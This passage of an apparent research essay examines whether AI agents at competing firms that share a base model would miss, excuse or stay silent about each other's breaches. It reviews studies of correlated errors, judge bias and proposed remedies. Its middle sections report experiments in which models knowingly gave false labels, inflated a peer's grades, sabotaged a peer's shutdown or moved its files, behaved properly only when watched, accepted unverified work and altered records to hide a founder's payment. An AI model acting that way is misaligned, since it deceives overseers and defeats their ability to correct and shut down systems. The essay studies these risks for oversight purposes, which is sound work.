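Var(outcome)/(Var(outcome) + Var(forecast)) = 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86.

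Two sources of pure noise would therefore look more alike than the three models did. Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those figures come from an earlier study by other researchers. A fair comparison would apply the same calculation to individual people answering the same 568 questions. Kim and colleagues' analysis of résumé scores has a similar weakness, because they measured each model's error by subtracting the same human rating from the model's score.

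All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias. They were also less accurate than the combined forecast of Metaculus users, which had a mean squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model.

Spiro then looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. If they had, human customers and officials would be less likely to catch what the firms' AI systems miss. The test used 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Metaculus users' forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, but they also moved towards the truth, and once Spiro accounted for that, no clear influence remained. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, so it can't rule one out. Metaculus users are unusually skilled,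 and people with less experience may defer to AI more.

A comparison across five topics suggests that the influence may have run from people to the models. Before ChatGPT, people overestimated the chance of "yes" most on the topics where the models later did the same, such as technology (correlation 0.87). The resemblance vanished afterwards, but with five topics either result could be due to chance. If the models did learn these errors from people, replacing human managers with AI would mostly preserve old blind spots rather than create new ones, and human-run competitors would have missed some of the same breaches.

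### Models that write alike

Models from different companies also tend to write similar things when there is no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had more than 70 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale where 1 is the highest possible similarity. Responses to the same request from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, whereas randomly paired responses scored 0.1 to 0.2. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models called it a river. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for phone cases.

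The baseline is disputed here too. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two sensible answers to the same request will resemble each other more than answers to unrelated requests. They compared responses that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found that 20% to 32% of these pairs had similarity scores above 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Responses to the same request in the original study passed that level two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team had usable human answers to compare with the models'.

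*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models for single words. When the models were asked for a tree, 95% of the answers were "oak", and when they were asked for a tool, 95% were "hammer". When they could pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Parikh could compare 20 of the 96 categories with records of what people say, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them. Models that avoided the most common answer often agreed on a substitute. For example, "mustard" made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

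*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an experiment in which models from four providers proposed research hypotheses. Ten hypotheses from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models contained only 3.6. This overlap could matter to investigators, who have to think of possible explanations before checking them. If several competitors asked their AI systems how a rival might be hiding its losses, they might all investigate the same few possibilities.

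Writing alike is nevertheless a poor guide to failing alike. In Tieman and Markou's data, the excess of shared mistakes was about 0.14 both for the models whose writing was closest in meaning and for those whose writing was furthest apart. A measure based on file compression predicted it better. If C(x) is the size of a text x after compression, and xy is two texts joined together, the distance between them is

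[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))]/max(C(x), C(y)).

The distance is small when the texts share many sequences, because the second text then adds little to the compressed size. After Tieman and Markou removed the effect of character frequency, the most distant pairs of models had an excess of 0.086, about half the 0.167 of the closest pairs.

### From exam questions to fraud

None of these studies tested whether different models miss the same fraud or the same attempt to seize control of a payment network. Exams mostly measure knowledge and reasoning on problems with agreed answers, whereas a competitor usually sees only part of another firm's records and has to decide whether anything is wrong. Training data may also include thousands of practice exams but few or no examples of an AI-run firm taking over its industry.

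*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) probably comes closest to testing whether different models make the same mistakes. Models from six developers answered questions whose evidence was buried in other material, and they tended to be right and wrong on the same questions. The correlation was 0.21 under one scoring method and higher under another. The paper has no baseline for independence, so it draws no conclusion about how well the models would serve as backups for one another.

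A direct test would plant many kinds of fraud in realistic company records, give the records to human auditors and to models from several developers, and count the frauds that the auditors found but every model missed. Real breaches are harder to catch than exam questions because the offender chooses the case, and this test would not capture that. Suppose five competitors use unrelated models that each miss 40% of frauds. All five would miss a given fraud only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), but an offender that devised 100 sufficiently different versions of a scheme could expect about one to get past all five. If the competitors rent their models through an API, the offender can rent the same models and test each version first, much as it could with a copy of a shared model.

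## Whether an AI agent reports another agent's breach

An AI agent may notice something odd in a rival organization's accounts and still not report it. To report a breach, the agent has to judge that the conduct is one, then tell somebody who can act. Sharing a base model with the rival's agent could interfere with both steps, because the agent might excuse conduct that resembles its own, or might recognize the breach and protect the other agent anyway.

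### Judges that favour similar models

Developers often use one AI model to mark the work of another. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such judges are more lenient towards models like themselves. They gave 39 models the same exam questions twice, with and without answer options. Nine models then marked the answers written without options as right or wrong, with no answer key. The researchers measured the similarity between each judge and candidate by how much more often the two chose the same multiple-choice option than unrelated models with the same accuracies would.

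All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, since a judge that is usually right will resemble candidates that are usually right. Adjusting for the candidates' accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A large Qwen judge, for instance, accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers but only 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

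Shared errors alone could produce this leniency without any favouritism, as they did when Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the other models. Goel and colleagues also point out that their finding is a correlation. Establishing the cause would require making a model less like its judge without changing its abilities, which nobody knows how to do.

Later studies compared how different judges rated the same answer, to control for its quality. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the judges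 the models' names slightly reduced the gap, so the judges seem to have responded to something in the text. This matters for competitors that share a base model, because a copy of the judge may have written the rival's reports and explanations. However, doctors had not finished ranking the answers, so it is unclear whether each judge overrated its own answer or the others underrated it.

The preference is weaker when the judge and the candidate are different models from one family. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families compared pairs of answers that none of them had written. Each judge supported its own family's answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. The judges could also predict text from their own family more easily, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%. But the judges were unreliable overall,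 picking a different winner in 55% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places.

Other results are mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no significant family preference in the three families it examined. None of these judges had to decide whether conduct was lawful. A bias of a few points could affect a borderline case, such as whether an aggressive discount counts as predatory pricing, but it would probably not lead a judge to excuse a forged invoice.

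### Wrong labels given knowingly

A judge can also recognize what happened and report something else. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, showed AI judges 18 records in which a Claude model had clearly refused its operator's instructions to help with either mass surveillance or experiments meant to distress AI systems. The judges had to label whether the model had followed its instructions. The researchers told them that developers would use any "non-compliant" label to train future models not to refuse such instructions.

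Five Claude judges gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of cases, compared with 1% to 14% for models from four other developers. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the false label would discourage refusals, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%. The judges often acknowledged the refusal in their written reasoning before giving the false label. When they could decline to label a record, they usually did, but some Claude models still gave the wrong label in up to 27% of cases.

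The judges acted as if they had an agent-neutral goal about how future models should behave. Copies in competing firms might share such a goal and shield each other to advance it. But Lynch and colleagues chose records about issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, and the model that refused was always Claude. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish loyalty to Claude from approval of the refusals. Showing the same judges refusals by GPT or Gemini models would help distinguish them. The judges were also protecting a model that had declined to do harm, and they might treat one that had defrauded its customers differently.

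### Protecting another model from shutdown

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) more directly examines the choice between reporting another agent and protecting it. The study tested eight models from six developers: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. In each scenario, the model worked for a fictional AI company, either grading another AI's work or managing a server that held the other AI's files. Doing the job properly would lead to the other AI's shutdown. Nobody asked the model to prevent this, and it knew only how well the two had worked together before.

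All eight models sometimes protected the other AI, which the researchers call a peer. They gave it better grades than it deserved, interfered with its shutdown or moved its files to safety. Some behaved properly only when they thought people were watching. The rates varied widely between models and scenarios. Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of a friendly peer in 99.7% of trials (Kahn, 2026, *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*). Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused openly and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. Models protected a peer less, but still to some extent, when the two had worked together badly.

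The researchers varied the peer's record as a partner. Neither their summary nor a later replication mentions comparing copies of the tested model with models from other companies, so the results do not show whether sharing a base model strengthens the protection. Models from all six developers showed the behaviour, which suggests it is not limited to one base model.

The replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, repeated the main tests on five of the models and found effects in the same direction in most scenarios, although the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20 percentage points. It also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. Across four models, protection did not differ significantly between humans and AIs. This is evidence against a specific loyalty among AI systems and is consistent with a more general reluctance to harm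 others. Within one Qwen family, larger models tended to protect peers less.

Potter and colleagues do not claim to know why models behave this way. Kahn reports several possible explanations, including role-play, patterns in the training data and safety training that makes models too reluctant to cause harm. The researchers also mention "AI solidarity" as a possibility in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026). Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) quotes John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai, who found the result unsurprising because models learn from people, who tend to protect each other. Other critics suspected that the models had recognized an artificial test. Yujin Potter replied that "peer-preservation" describes an outcome and does not imply that models have a motive to protect each other.

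One objection to earlier shutdown experiments is that their prompts stressed how important the model's goal was. Google DeepMind found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves without such wording. Dawn Song, who led the peer-preservation research, told Kahn that her team's prompts did not include that wording. The behaviour is not universal, however. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang gave four models shutdown decisions and found three patterns, including full compliance.

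Unlike the models in these experiments, a competitor's agent would stand to gain from a peer's shutdown. A rival's punishment may also be a fine or a lost contract, which an agent might be less reluctant to cause. If models are indeed reluctant to cause shutdowns, a regulator might receive more reports by fining the owners of offending agents than by switching the agents off.

### Agents that keep approving each other's work

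Agents can also stop enforcing a rule because they have become used to ignoring it. In *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026), pairs of agents checked each other's judgments about whether a piece of code contained a bug. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing a complete log, but messages were limited to 200 characters and the logs were at least ten times that long, so an agent that followed the rule had to reject everything. Agents earned points for verdicts that matched the true quality of the work. Accepting usually earned more, and many pairs began to accept work they had not properly verified.

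Cahyono saved 15 histories per model at the point where both agents had accepted unverified work twice, then continued each history under different conditions.

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which both accepted, reward continuing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Rounds in which both accepted, told that the reward had stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
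| Rounds in which both accepted, no reward and both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Verdicts in which the remaining agent accepted, no reward and new partner | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Verdicts in which the newcomer accepted, no reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The newcomer was a fresh copy of the same model, but it never accepted unverified work, while its partner often did. The agents' memory of working together evidently sustained this habit, and sharing a model was not enough to pass it on. This suggests that a new entrant might object to a practice that established competitors have come to tolerate, even if they all use the same base model.

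The newcomer's resistance depended on the incentive. In separate runs where the reward continued, newcomers also began accepting unverified work. Within five rounds, both agents had accepted unverified work together at least twice in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, 13 of 15 Gemini runs and all 15 DeepSeek runs. This also happened in 69 of 90 runs that paired different models. Giving one firm a different base model might do little to restore honest checking if accepting unverified work remains profitable.

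Punishment had uneven effects. An unexplained 10-point penalty for each unverified acceptance made no significant difference. When an audit message named the violation, joint acceptance fell to 19% of rounds for GPT-6-Luna but only to 82% and 86% for the other two models.

The rule was also impossible to satisfy, which makes the agents' behaviour easier to excuse. When Cahyono allowed complete logs and planted faulty work, agents that had been accepting each other's work accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. They could still recognize faults, and did so once they could see the evidence. The agents were also partners on a task, so neither could win customers by exposing the other.

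### Agents that report wrongdoing

Some models readily report another agent. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave 420 teams of agents coding tasks that nobody could complete honestly, because one automated test contradicted the instructions. In some teams, a scripted teammate announced in the team chat that it had cheated. Claude models mentioned the admission in 87% to 97% of their final reports, and the other models in 0% to 20%.

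Suppose a firm has four rivals that would each independently report a breach 10% of the time. The chance that at least one would report it is 34%. If one of the four switched to a model that reports 90% of the time, that chance would rise to 93%. One rival using such a model would provide most of the protection, and the market would be safer still if every firm used it. If every firm used a model that never reports, adding firms would not make a report more likely.

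Real competitors may report breaches less often than these rates suggest. The teammate had confessed, so the agents did not have to investigate, and they had to write a final report anyway. The confession also made the agents slightly more likely to cheat too (66% did, compared with 63% when the teammate was silent). A teammate that described handling the problem honestly had a larger effect, reducing cheating to 56%.

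Reporting to outsiders is less predictable. In another of Lynch and colleagues' simulations, a founder closing a company tried to conceal a $35,000 payment from investors. In some runs, GPT-5.5 warned the investors without permission. But in 13 of 20 runs, it altered or created company records in ways that could hide evidence against the founder. OpenAI instructs its models to refuse to help with such conduct and not to act as whistleblowers on their own initiative. Anthropic similarly directs Claude to raise concerns or decline.

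Those rules address an agent that turns against the person it works for. Reporting a competitor creates no such conflict if the firm has asked its agent to do it. But if competitors share a model whose developer discourages unprompted reporting, their agents might all stay silent unless the firms have told them to report. The system described in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) gives every agent a way to report others and a stated responsibility to use it. A report can lead to a ban for the offender.

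Without such an instruction, agents may not think to report a breach even when they disapprove of it. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the attack was wrong, yet the investigators found none that tried to alert a human. Competition can lead agents to complain about each other, as when GPT-5.6 Sol complained about Opus 5 to the simulated management of their vending machines.

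### Why a competitor would report

An agent that wants its own firm to profit has a reason to report a rival's breach, because the firm gains when the rival loses customers. Suppose a successful complaint would be worth v to the firm, the authority acts on complaints with probability a, and complaining costs k. The agent should then report when av > k, even if it doesn't care about the victims. Running on the same base model as the offender does not reduce v. An agent that cares only about an agent-neutral goal lacks this motive, and it has a reason to keep quiet if the breach advances that goal.

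With several rivals, however, each may leave the complaint to another. Suppose the authority always acts, so every rival gains v if anyone reports, but only those that report pay k. Let each of n identical rivals stay silent with probability x. Reporting and waiting are equally attractive when

v − k = v(1 − xⁿ⁻¹),

which gives x = (k/v)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that nobody reports is xⁿ. If k is a tenth of v, that chance is 1% with two rivals and about 6% with five. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. In this case, adding competitors makes silence more likely. Firms that differ can avoid the problem if the one with the most to gain reports first, but copies in similar positions may find it harder to settle on which of them should act.

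A shared base model can also make reporting costly. If an authority traces the breach to a flaw in the model, it may restrict the model for everyone, including the firm that complained. Suppose a complaint would bring a firm 20 in new business but has a 30% chance of leading to a restriction that would cost it 100. The expected value of complaining is 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −10, so an agent concerned only with its own firm's profit would stay silent. A competitor using an unrelated model would not face that cost and might gain from the restriction.

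### The untested case

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI agents report a serious breach by a rival firm's agent that runs on the same base model. Researchers could test this in a simulated market where one firm takes control of a payment system its competitors need, and each competitor has clear evidence and a way to alert an authority. They would compare competitors that share the offender's base model with competitors that do not, keeping their instructions and records the same. Telling only some agents which model the offender uses would show whether knowing about the connection matters. Varying the penalty between a fine, the shutdown of the offending agent and a restriction on the base model would help to separate agents' reluctance to harm another AI from concern for their own firm's profit.

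## Ways to make competitors more independent

Rivals that share a base model might all overlook a breach, take part in it or keep quiet about it, so one remedy is to have them use different models. Some firms would then have to use a model they consider second best, and researchers disagree about how valuable variety is.

### Whether diversity is worth having

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a tool that improves each firm's decisions can make the firms' decisions worse as a group. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every firm that uses it the same ranking. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

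If both firms buy the algorithm's list, whichever hires second has to take the list's second choice. A firm with its own ranking can often do better. Let π₁ and π₂ be the values of the top two candidates in its ranking, and σ₁ the value of the top candidate in an independent ranking of equal accuracy. Under common assumptions about errors,

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0,

which means that even when the two rankings disagree about who is best, each one's first choice is better on average than its second. Kleinberg and Raghavan also assumed that a firm does better when its competitor's ranking is less accurate. They proved that some algorithm is then good enough for each firm to prefer it, whatever the other firm does, although the two would make better hires overall if both relied on people.

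The loss from sharing is small in the examples. It is about 4% in an example with three candidates. In another, with three firms, the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. For some patterns of error, sharing makes no difference or helps.

The loss could be much larger in monitoring. Suppose the best model misses 30% of breaches and every other model misses 40%. If five firms all use the best model and their copies miss the same breaches, 30% of breaches go undetected by every firm. If they used five unrelated models that each miss 40%, only about 1% would. If just one firm switched to an unrelated model, the share would fall from 30% to 12%, but that firm would have a worse monitor, and much of the benefit would go to its competitors and their customers.

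### From hiring to defection

Hedden and Raghavan argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that monoculture does less harm than people fear. The best-known objection to monoculture is that every employer will reject a person whom the shared algorithm rates badly. They reply that the number of jobs is fixed. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 applicants, ten people will be left without work however many algorithms the firms use, and the runner-up at one firm may get the next job. This reply doesn't apply to breaches, because all the rivals can miss the same fraud or defect in the same week. Hedden and Raghavan accept that it also fails for film awards, since every jury can choose the same actor.

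Their answer to the worry about gaming doesn't apply here either. A single algorithm gives all applicants the same target, but they point out that applicants can also game a varied market by concentrating on one firm's algorithm. That works because an applicant needs only one offer, whereas an offender has to get past every rival that could stop it, so fooling one of several different models is not enough.

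They give more weight to the objection that several algorithms contain more information than one. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms with separate algorithms hired better people than firms that shared an equally accurate one. A shared algorithm that averaged all the separate scores did slightly better still. This supports pooled monitoring, in which a regulator would run several models on every firm's records. However, averaging could obscure the score of the one model that recognized a fraud, and anyone who compromised the pooled system would weaken the monitoring of every firm. Pooling would also not make the firms' own conduct more independent.

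Hedden and Raghavan expect market forces to limit the damage from monoculture, because a firm with new information can hire good people whom its rivals overlooked. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) supports this view with a tight bound on the welfare loss in one kind of hiring market, where monoculture seems to pose no grave risk. A firm that discovers a rival's breach keeps less of the benefit than one that hires an overlooked candidate, so it has less incentive to be different.

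The objection they find most compelling is that a shared algorithm explores too little. If a good option has a run of bad luck, everyone who sees those results may abandon it, but groups with separate records may still discover that it is good. They prove that, over a long enough period, separate groups identify the better of two options more often. They also note that a little randomness can restore exploration, and that many online platforms already experiment deliberately. Monitors that always search the same part of a competitor's accounts have a similar problem, and assigning them different parts would be an easy remedy.

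Monoculture keeps one advantage among AI-run competitors, since a single algorithm is easier to inspect and correct than many that interact. Testers could concentrate on one widely used model, and its developer could train it not to defect. But Hedden and Raghavan largely limit their defence of monoculture to markets that resemble hiring, where each opportunity can go to only one person. Variety is worth more when a breach can succeed only if every rival fails to stop it.

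### Disclosing which models are related

The least intrusive remedy is to require developers and vendors to tell regulators and trading partners which models a product was built from. An insurer could then choose an auditing product unrelated to its own model, and a regulator could avoid using a copy of a firm's AI to investigate that firm.

The paperwork for disclosing which base models firms use would be cheap, but disclosure could help offenders. A firm that learned its rivals use the same base model could test a planned breach on that model first, and Drexler lists such knowledge among the conditions that favour collusion. Regulators could keep the full record confidential and tell a trading partner only whether two particular products share a base model.

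The record would have gaps, because developers would not admit to secret distillation and firms that buy their AI from vendors could not complete the record alone. The Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis to monitor cross-border risks, has had similar trouble. In an October 2025 report, it said that dependence on outside suppliers and correlation between markets are particularly hard to monitor because data are limited and AI systems lack transparency.

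### Limiting how many organizations depend on one model

Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman, whom Hedden and Raghavan quote, proposed making it illegal for one company's algorithm to dominate a whole sector of hiring or lending. A similar rule for AI-run firms might allow no more than two of a country's six largest payment companies to use the same base model. The rule would also have to cover the authorities that investigate those companies.

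Limiting how many competitors can use the same foundation model would reduce the largest common cause of correlated behaviour. Firms would probably not diversify voluntarily, since each prefers the best model, and the limit would leave some of them with a worse one. If the best model is also the least likely to defect, the limit would push some firms toward worse conduct. Using more models also raises the chance that at least one firm defects, which matters if one firm can do great harm alone.

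The limit fails if regulators count models with different names as separate even when they share a lineage, or if unrelated models behave alike. Sellers with different language models have kept prices high together, although Keppo and colleagues found that a Q-learning agent, a different kind of algorithm, prevented sustained collusion with a language model. The limit would also be hard to maintain in an emergency. If a legal order withdrew one model, the firms using it might all need the same substitute, and a regulator would have to choose between suspending the limit and leaving payment companies without their agents.

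### Watchers that do not share the model

Adding a different kind of monitor, such as a human auditor, can help more than replacing the firms' own models. In the earlier example, four rivals with a shared blind spot noticed about 70% of breaches, and adding more rivals hardly raised that figure. Adding a human auditor who caught only 30% of breaches, but was equally likely to catch those inside and outside the blind spot, would raise it to 79%. But auditors are slow and expensive, and they may share some of the models' blind spots, because models may have learned them from people.

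Fixed rules are faster. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested them in a simulated market where two firms chose how much to produce of each of two goods. The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each specializing in one good. The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each of three conditions.

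In one condition, the agents had no rules about collusion, and in another, their prompts banned it. In the third, a program that used no language model compared production and market shares with fixed thresholds. It issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could suspend a firm from the market. Before each round, the agents read a notice of their current status and the possible penalties. The researchers scored collusion from 0 (no sign) to 4 (severe).

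| | No rules | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average score, identical models | 2.98 | 2.91 | 1.84 |
| Average score, different models | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |

In this market, enforcement with penalties reduced collusion in all six pairings, while the ban had little overall effect. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the ban than without it (3.60 against 2.93). Using different models did not reduce collusion.

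The threat alone was not enough, since the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. It also punished the same specialization and concentration that the researchers used to score collusion. Agents might therefore have learned to keep those numbers low without competing much harder, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could learn to game fixed thresholds. The measurements might also miss a new kind of breach.

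The right form of oversight may also depend on the model. In *Oversight is Not Compliance* (Anto and Vazquez, ICML 2026), pairs of agents set prices under a regulator that either recorded their decisions, asked them to revise a price once, or vetoed the price. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level. Requests for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below that level, while GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed too high under all three interventions.

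The agents' notes suggest why. DeepSeek treated the regulator's price cap as a target to exceed and GPT treated it as a limit to stay just under, while Claude described the resulting price as its own discovery about the market. Anto and Vazquez compared the agents' private notes, their public justifications and a form for disclosing their strategy. The form was the most informative, but none of the three reliably revealed what an agent was doing. If every firm uses the same model, a regulator can choose the intervention that works on it, but a bad choice will fail at every firm. In a mixed market, the regulator may need several interventions.

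Physical limits can work even if nobody understands an agent's strategy. For example, a payment network could require a person to turn a physical key before anyone can change who controls the network. This would also slow legitimate changes, and it would fail if an agent persuaded the keyholder or found another way into the network.

### Training models to fail in different cases

Developers might also try to make related models fail in different cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies whether a developer with a single dataset can train several models that are individually accurate and rarely all wrong about the same case. The answer depends on whether the errors come from missing data or from the randomness of training.

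Suppose that a kind of fraud makes up a fraction p of all cases. A dataset of t/p randomly chosen cases contains no example of it with probability

(1 − p)^(t/p) ≈ e^(−t).

Reducing that probability to 1% requires t to be about 4.6, and reducing it to 0.1% requires about 6.9. Training more models on the same dataset doesn't help, because if the fraud is missing from the dataset, none of the models is trained on it. Cohen and colleagues prove that for some learning problems, the developer can only bring the chance of joint failure down to γ with a dataset larger by a factor that grows with log(1/γ).

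Extra models do help when the errors come from random choices during training, such as the order of the examples. The proof requires the training method to be replicable, meaning that if the developer repeats the same random choices with a fresh dataset, the model usually gives the same answer. Let q be the chance that one model is wrong about a case, and ρ the chance that two such repetitions disagree. If q is below one half, then for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of datasets, k models trained with different random choices are all wrong with probability at most

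(2q + √ρ)^k.

If q is 0.1 and ρ is 0.01, this limit is 0.3^k, or 0.24% for five models, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. But replicable training needs a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues say it is usually more efficient to give each model a separate part of the data, so that the chance that all k models fail is q^k, where q is now the error rate of a model trained on one part.

Neither method generally repairs a blind spot in a shared base model. Suppose that 10% of possible base models would make a firm's monitor miss a certain fraud 90% of the time, and the rest would make it miss the fraud 5% of the time. The average miss rate is then 13.5%. Five monitors with separately trained base models would all miss the fraud with probability 0.135⁵, or about 0.00004. If they shared one base model but were fine-tuned independently, the probability would be about 0.059 (0.1 × 0.9⁵, plus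 a negligible amount), which is over 1,000 times higher. Repeating the fine-tuning with new random choices would not change this probability.

These theorems concern programs that answer yes-or-no questions that have a correct answer. They apply more naturally to monitoring than to conduct, because an agent may defect without making a mistake.

### Staggered updates and joint tests

If competitors adopted new versions of a model at different times, a harmful change would reach some of them while the others still had the old version. But some firms would keep known flaws for longer, and an attacker could study the new version to learn what the developer had fixed. Urgent security fixes would therefore need an exception. Staggered adoption also fails if both versions have the flaw, or if the new version behaves well until it has a rare opportunity to misbehave, which might not appear until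 every firm has switched.

Members of the Bank of England's AI consortium warned that similar models could make correlated errors even when they come from different vendors (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2025). A regulator could test directly for shared failures by planting the same breaches in the records that every firm monitors and counting how many all the firms miss. If no breach in a random sample of 300 is missed by all the firms, the regulator can be about 95% confident that the true rate of such misses for breaches of that kind is below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce that result only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

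Riemer, Tosato and colleagues have called for developers to obtain behavioural certification before their models can make market decisions. Certifying models one at a time would not reveal whether they all fail on the same cases, so the certifier would have to compare their mistakes. Joint tests of several models are expensive, because the regulator needs realistic records and has to keep the planted breaches out of training data. They can also fail, because newer models may recognize a test and a real offender would look for a breach the test did not include.

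### Capping what a breach can gain

A cap on gains can work even if monitoring does not improve. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give a simpler version of the earlier deterrence condition,

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the probability that evidence of collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected loss from that penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If a breach would bring in 10 and a shared blind spot lowers the chance of a penalty from 50% to 5%, the smallest penalty that deters it rises from 20 to 200, which may be more than the firm owns. Beyond that point, a larger fine deters nothing, and the remaining options are better detection or a smaller gain.

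A regulator could limit how much an agent may transfer in a day, or split control of a payment network among several organizations. It could also require a waiting period before a transfer of control. If auditors had a week to cancel the transfer, people could still reverse a breach that rivals would otherwise have to stop within minutes.

Under a cap on gains, honest firms would lose some large or urgent deals. The cap also fails if offenders can split one breach into many small ones, or if several firms defect together and each stays under its own limit, so it has to apply to their combined gains as well. If an offender is certain that nobody will detect a breach, any gain is worth taking, so the cap limits the damage but doesn't deter the breach.

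### Where financial regulators stand

Financial regulators have done the most about shared suppliers, although most of their rules concern service failures. The UK can designate a company as a critical third party if a failure of its services could threaten the financial system. Oversight of the first four began on July 13, 2026, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026). These four Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies provide cloud and technology services. They must manage risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents.

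In November, the UK finance ministry added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to its list of critical third parties, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. None of the nine companies now on the list is a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Some of the cloud companies sell access to AI models, but the oversight covers only services that regulators consider systemic. The European Union has a similar regime with 19 designated providers, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*.

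In April, Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized the ministry for not committing to bring major AI and cloud companies into the regime by the end of the year (Insurance Journal, 2026). After the first designations, the committee said the government might need to consider specific AI firms as well, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

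Regulators recognize that systems can fail together while all are still running. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned in April 2025 that common weaknesses in models could lead firms to misprice credit, and that AI could make their trading more correlated. The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that, a year later, the Bank said it was testing for "herding", in which AI systems make similar trades and deepen a market fall. Herding is close to correlated conduct, but a test for it would not show whether banks' AI systems all miss the same fraud.

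International work is less advanced. The FSB (2025) described authorities' monitoring of AI as still at an early stage and proposed indicators of how critical, concentrated and replaceable suppliers are. In June 2026 it published a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI, but its decisions are not binding. In an August letter, its chair, Andrew Bailey, told financial institutions and technology providers to prepare for disruption at several firms or shared suppliers at once, according to The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI most immediate concern to global finance*. He also asked for the ability to rebuild critical systems from scratch after a cyberattack, ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported. None of these measures limits how many competitors may use the same base model.

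### Six firms on three base models

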